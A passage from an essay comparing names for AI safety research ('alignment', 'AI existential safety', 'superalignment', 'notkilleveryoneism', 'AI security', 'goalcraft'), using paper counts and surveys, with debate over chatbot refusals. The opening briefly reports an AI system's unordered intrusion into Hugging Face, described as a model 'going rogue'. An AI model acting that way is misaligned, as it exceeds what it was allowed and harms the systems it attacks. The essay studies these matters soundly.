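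That remedy is reasonable for an intrusion that other people can study and repair, but less convincing for a system that nobody could stop, because publishing its weights would put more copies beyond anyone's control. Delangue asked OpenAI for records, not weights, so he didn't have to face that problem.

The attack made it easier to talk about machines acting on their own. Cointelegraph described it as a real-world glimpse of models "going rogue", and opened its report with an old remark by Sam Altman that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. A Hacker News thread that Willison commented on called it OpenAI's "accidental attack", and he filed his own posts under "accidental-cyberattacks". "Accidental" suits an attack that no person ordered. This kind of danger fits badly into the division between safety and security, since the intrusion was an accident for OpenAI and a hostile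 act for Hugging Face.

These responses came from an executive, a developer and the trade press, who may not speak for the people who trade models on forums. None of them concluded from the attack that companies should stop releasing weights. By September, Hugging Face was joking about the attack. It had added a note for AI agents to the file on its website that explains how security researchers can report flaws. In the note, which Willison reproduced, the company told agents looking for vulnerabilities that they had no need to break in because a well-known hacking benchmark was publicly available, and added, "And maybe dump your weights on Hugging Face while you are at it."

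## Comparing the names: who used them, and whether they kept their meaning

A replacement for "AI safety" or "alignment" works only if the people it describes use it, it keeps its meaning as it spreads, and outsiders can see that it doesn't refer to a chatbot's content policy. A name can meet one of these conditions but not the others. "Notkilleveryoneism", for example, has mostly kept its meaning, but few researchers would want it on a grant application.

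### Which names researchers use

Nobody seems to have published a yearly count of how often all these names appear in the titles and abstracts of research papers, which would be the best evidence of their use. Several studies do measure how fast the research grew. *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) counted articles on the Alignment Forum and on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before publication. The yearly total rose from fewer than 20 in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) also found growth from 2016 in the papers it reviewed, but many of those were about how machines can learn by trial and error without doing damage in the process, which is closer to the example in *Concrete Problems* of a robot knocking over a vase than to human extinction.

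*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) has the largest count, covering 69,290 papers accepted by ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), when they overtook the 1,213 papers on AI ethics. A separate count on the EA Forum, limited to three machine-learning conferences, put safety's share at 0.3% in 2019 and 8.3% in 2026, with one of the 2026 conferences still to come.

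Both counts used a language model, rather than a word search, to decide from each title and abstract what the paper was about. Silva avoided keywords because "alignment" can also mean lining up two images. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, gives another older meaning, which is matching the words of a Chinese sentence to those of an English one. A search for "alignment" would pick up all of these. A search for "AI existential safety" would miss everyone who works on extinction without using the phrase.

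Because a model read the papers, the result depends on the definition it was given. Silva defined safety narrowly, focusing on highly capable systems that pursue the wrong goals, escape control or help people do serious harm, and classed most work on social bias as "ethics". When a second model judged whether a paper's concern with safety or ethics was central enough to count, it gave the same answer as the first 85% of the time. Corrected for chance, agreement was only 0.46, where 1 is perfect. A human reviewer then sided with the first model in 29 of 34 disagreements. The rise is too steep for such errors to explain, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

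Even with the narrow definition, few of these papers focus on extinction. About 72% of them deal with interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) or alignment training. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers are mainly about control, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk, so Silva concludes that research on catastrophic risk makes up 1.3% of the field's output. That figure is probably too low, because someone who studies a model's internals may well be trying to detect scheming, and a lot of work on extinction is never presented at a conference. But the typical vocabulary of the abstracts, such as "harmful", "outputs" and "jailbreak", would suit a team that maintains a content policy just as well.

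Among the newer names, "alignment" has done best with researchers. AAAI, a large AI conference, gave alignment its own special track in 2026. The call for papers, quoted in *Alignment*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, lists "value alignment and reward modeling" as the first topic, so the track is open to people who train chatbots. Companies also publish on the subject. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted 255 corporate papers on "safety and reliability" between January 2020 and March 2025. These made up a fifth of the companies' papers on generative AI, compared with about 14% for universities. The corporate papers were concentrated in alignment and testing.

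None of these studies counts "AI existential safety", "superalignment" or "notkilleveryoneism" separately. "AI existential safety" has an academic history and is used by fellowships. A few papers and explainers have continued to use "superalignment" since OpenAI's team ended, and "notkilleveryoneism" appears mainly in newsletters and forums. These examples show that people use the names, but not how many people do.

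### The names in four cases

The table tests each name on four cases: a chatbot declines to write erotic fiction, a model gives someone real help with a biological weapon, a self-driving car crashes, and a superhuman system acts against its developers. The answer before each slash follows the name's definition, and the answer after it follows common use. The definitions are Harding and Kirk-Giannini's for "AI safety", Christiano's for "alignment", Critch's for "AI existential safety", OpenAI's for "superalignment" and the British government's for "AI security". For "notkilleveryoneism", the definition is the literal meaning.

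| Name | Declines erotic fiction | Helps with a biological weapon | Car crashes | Superhuman system acts against its developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | If refusing prevents harm / Yes | Yes / Yes | Yes / Sometimes | Yes / Yes |
| Alignment | Depends whose wishes count / Yes | Depends whose wishes count / Yes | Only if the car had the wrong aim / Rarely | Yes / Yes |
| AI existential safety | No / No | If it threatens humanity / Sometimes | No / No | If it threatens humanity / Yes |
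| AI notkilleveryoneism | No / No | If everyone could die / Sometimes | No / No | If everyone could die / Yes |
| Superalignment | No / No | Not with today's models / No | No / No | Yes / Yes |
| AI security | No / No | Yes / Yes | If someone attacked the car / Rarely | Yes / Sometimes |

Only "AI safety" and "alignment" cover the refusal to write erotic fiction, and that depends more on how people use the terms than on their definitions. The four replacements all exclude it, so in principle any of them would separate extinction from ordinary content rules. The weapon case complicates this separation because the usual remedy is also a refusal. Some refusals therefore fall under "AI security", and also under "AI existential safety" if the weapon could threaten humanity.

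People who define "AI safety" carefully also disagree about whether it covers the weapon case. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as avoiding *unintended* harm, which would exclude a terrorist who gets a working recipe, because the terrorist intends the harm. One researcher on the Alignment Forum uses a similar definition and accepts the odd consequence that if an evil person used an obedient AI to kill everyone, this would still count as successful "AGI safety". The researcher compares this to nuclear weapons safety, which doesn't cover a deliberate, authorised launch. Under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition, preventing that massacre would be a central task of AI safety.

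At least in use, every name covers superhuman AI, since that is the danger most of their users had in mind, but the names differ in what else they cover. "AI safety" has widened and then partly narrowed again. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, Krueger thinks the term has "come full circle" and is again shorthand for existential safety, although it also covers a larger set of concerns. Someone new to the term today could encounter either meaning.

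### What outsiders take the words to mean

Surveys tend to ask people whether they are worried about AI, but seldom what they think terms like "AI safety" mean. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of researchers, found that 70% thought AI safety research should have a higher priority. The examples in the survey's definition of such research included long-term existential risks, but also methods for measuring bias in AI models. Someone who cared only about bias could therefore have supported a higher priority too. The figure shows that a broad name attracts support, but not which dangers people had in mind.

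*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts. Of these, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running. Most could evidently accept the concern in plain words without knowing the field's vocabulary. But the sample is small, and the survey didn't compare one name with another.

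Nor did a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes how attendees' estimates of the risk, and the priority they gave it, changed from before the talk to after it. The survey measured the talk's effect on people who chose to come, and a different title for the talk might have drawn a different audience.

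No published experiment seems to isolate the association Yitz worried about, between "AI safety" and chatbots that refuse requests. Researchers could easily run one by giving random groups of people the same description of extinction research under different names, then asking each group whether the work involves restricting what chatbots write. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, still lists large surveys of terminology and tests of whether people understand new definitions among its suggested projects.

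The remaining evidence is anecdotal, such as Aaronson's confusion of ethics with safety or the programmer who blamed Gebru and Yudkowsky together. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, Krueger jokes that the AI ethics people think the safety people are the same as the accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, while the accelerationists think the safety people are the same as the ethicists. If he is right, outsiders make two opposite mistakes, and a name that corrects one could encourage the other. For example, the name "superalignment" may make people less likely to mistake the work for a campaign against offensive chatbots, but more likely to mistake it for a plan to build a superintelligence.

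### Why names lose their meaning

When a name succeeds, new people adopt it, and they don't necessarily share the first users' reasons. In the EA Forum count, five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a link to an organisation or funder that the authors tracked, mostly ones dedicated to safety. By 2026 it was 150 of the 954 whose text they could retrieve, about one in six. The newcomers may simply work on something the word already seems to describe, but years earlier a forum commenter had predicted a more cynical motive. The commenter recalled that chemists relabelled their work as nanotechnology in the 2000s, when there was money in it, and expected computer science departments to do the same if governments started to fund AI safety.

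*AI Safety vs. AI Security* suggests that the seriousness of extreme risks helped make "AI safety" so prominent and so broad in international reports. That is nearly the reverse of Krueger's account, but both may be right. The field's association with ordinary engineering made it more respectable when it was small, and once it had influence, engineers could use that association to make their own work seem more urgent.

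Companies have their own reason to use these words for product work, since "aligned with human values" is a much more attractive description of a chatbot than "trained to follow our content policy". *The Empty Signifier Problem* (2023) describes "alignment" as a word everyone can endorse because each person means something different by it. It warns that this can make particular, mostly Western values seem universal, and asks researchers to state exactly what they are training a model to do. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger lists five confusions the word causes and observes that they all make the situation seem better than it is. Companies that sell AI therefore have little reason to clear them up.

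The meaning of a name also changes when people take it literally. One forum commenter had almost never heard companies use "alignment" or "existential risk" between about 2008 and 2023, then heard both a lot from around 2024. The commenter thought this was a common pattern, where someone coins a phrase with a precise meaning and other people interpret it from its ordinary words. Another commenter pointed out that AI is clearly a threat to the existence of some software companies. So "existential" can refer to a company going bankrupt, even though Critch chose the word because its meaning seemed obvious.

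Names also lose meaning when people shorten them, as when "AI existential safety" becomes "AI safety". The qualifier in "superalignment" is harder to drop because it is part of the word, and "notkilleveryoneism" has no qualifier to drop. Soares expected that even "alignment" would need a successor, and these two names suggest that a successor would last longer if people couldn't shorten it.

### The case for a broad name

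Some people don't regard the dilution of "AI safety" as a loss. Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which meaning of the term would be best, whatever its first users meant. The boundaries of a field affect who reads whose work, who gets funding and which experts politicians consult. With a broad definition, they argue, people would judge each project by how much harm it might prevent, and researchers on bias and on catastrophe would both take part in political discussions. Researchers on bias would take the name "AI existential safety" to mean that they aren't included.

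*Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) criticizes almost every label in use. Reserving "safety" for extinction implies that discrimination isn't a matter of safety for the people it hurts. "Alignment" can make a harm sound milder, and "long term" can sound self-congratulatory. Even "ethics" misleads, because some of the most prominent moral philosophers working on AI are longtermists, who give great weight to the far future. A later version, *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), compares AI safety to justice, which nearly everyone values in the abstract while disagreeing about what it requires. People could likewise share the name "AI safety" and argue openly about the details.

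Häggström describes two preliminary studies from 2023 which suggest that attention to one danger can help with the other. One found that AI ethics gained attention and resources after the publicity about extinction that spring. The other was an experiment in which people who had first encountered concerns about AI safety gave more support to work on AI ethics. He doesn't consider either conclusive. But if they are right, the two groups aren't competing for a fixed amount of attention, and a shared name might not harm either of them much.

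However, a shared name has not produced much shared work. Of the 254 papers on race that Silva found, only three described the harm in the language of safety. Several of the others found that toxicity filters or alignment training harmed racial minorities, especially speakers of African American English, and these were also presented as research on ethics. So complaints about content rules also come from academics who study racism. Silva's definition of safety excluded most work on bias, but that doesn't explain this result, because the study recorded each paper's vocabulary separately.

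Silva and Yudkowsky nearly contradict each other. Yudkowsky complained that the academic left had taken over "AI safety", whereas Silva's study argues that people preoccupied with catastrophe control the term and use it to push the topic of racism aside. Each could be partly right, because Yudkowsky was talking about which topics were fashionable, while the study relied on the safety frameworks of AI companies. Neither saw AI safety become the broad field that Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend.

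Another drawback of the coalition is that it attracts opponents. Someone who hates content filters may reject everything else that goes by the same name, as Yitz's supporter feared. A survey could help determine whether a broad name gains more allies than it loses, but nobody appears to have asked that question.

### Accidents, control and goalcraft

"AI accidents" was meant as a name that people worried about different dangers could share. An EA Forum essay from about 2017 proposed it in place of "AI risk", arguing that it put many dangers on one scale. The scale ran from racist algorithms in the courts and a household robot that cooks the cat when told "Cook something for dinner" to a machine that destroys humanity while making paperclips. A sceptic could accept the dangers at the low end and reject those at the high end without rejecting the whole subject. The word "accidents" also implies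 that harm doesn't require malice from anyone, including the machine.

One commenter replied that researchers might support preventing accidents because they were thinking of self-driving cars, so the field would gain agreement only by being vague about what it meant. Another thought the phrase didn't convey the size of the disaster and suggested "permanent loss of control of a hostile AI system". The next commenter thought that would remind people of science fiction. "AI accidents" would at least have excluded content policy, since a company that bans erotic fiction does so on purpose, though the essay predates that concern by years.

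Christiano preferred "AI control" before he settled on "alignment". Yudkowsky thought it sounded adversarial, as though the AI were a rocket already pointing the wrong way and people had to wrestle with it. A later EA Forum post proposed reviving the term, on the grounds that people will never agree about which values an AI should have but can agree that humanity should stay in charge. By then the term was acquiring a narrower meaning. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) lists control as one of several techniques, used to constrain a system's harmful behaviour, while alignment deals with its objectives. The term would also be a poor choice for winning over users who think AI companies are already too controlling.

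"Goalcraft" fits the argument about chatbots better. Its proposer wanted to split "alignment" into "aimability", which is getting an AI to do what its developer or user intends, and "goalcraft", which is deciding which goals lead to the best outcomes. In the proposer's Twitter polls, people split about evenly over which of these "alignment" meant. The distinction is very useful for discussing refusals. Making a model refuse reliably is a problem of aimability, while deciding that it should refuse erotic fiction is a question of goalcraft, on which an engineer has no special authority. But the proposer was thinking about who would choose a superintelligence's goals, not about chatbots, and the word doesn't seem to have spread.

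### Open letters

Researchers and their allies often addressed the public without naming the field. The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 asked AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* reports that more than 30,000 people signed it. The Statement on AI Risk, published two months later, warned of extinction and compared it to pandemics and nuclear war. The title of a July 2026 letter, "Pacing the Frontier", refers to the speed of development.

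Nobody is likely to mistake a pause or an extinction for a content filter, so this wording avoids the confusion that the new names were meant to prevent. It can't replace those names entirely, because conferences, job advertisements and research grants need a noun. It also didn't prevent disagreement. Many people who work on AI policy understood the pause letter and still criticised it, some because they thought it ignored the harm that AI was already doing.
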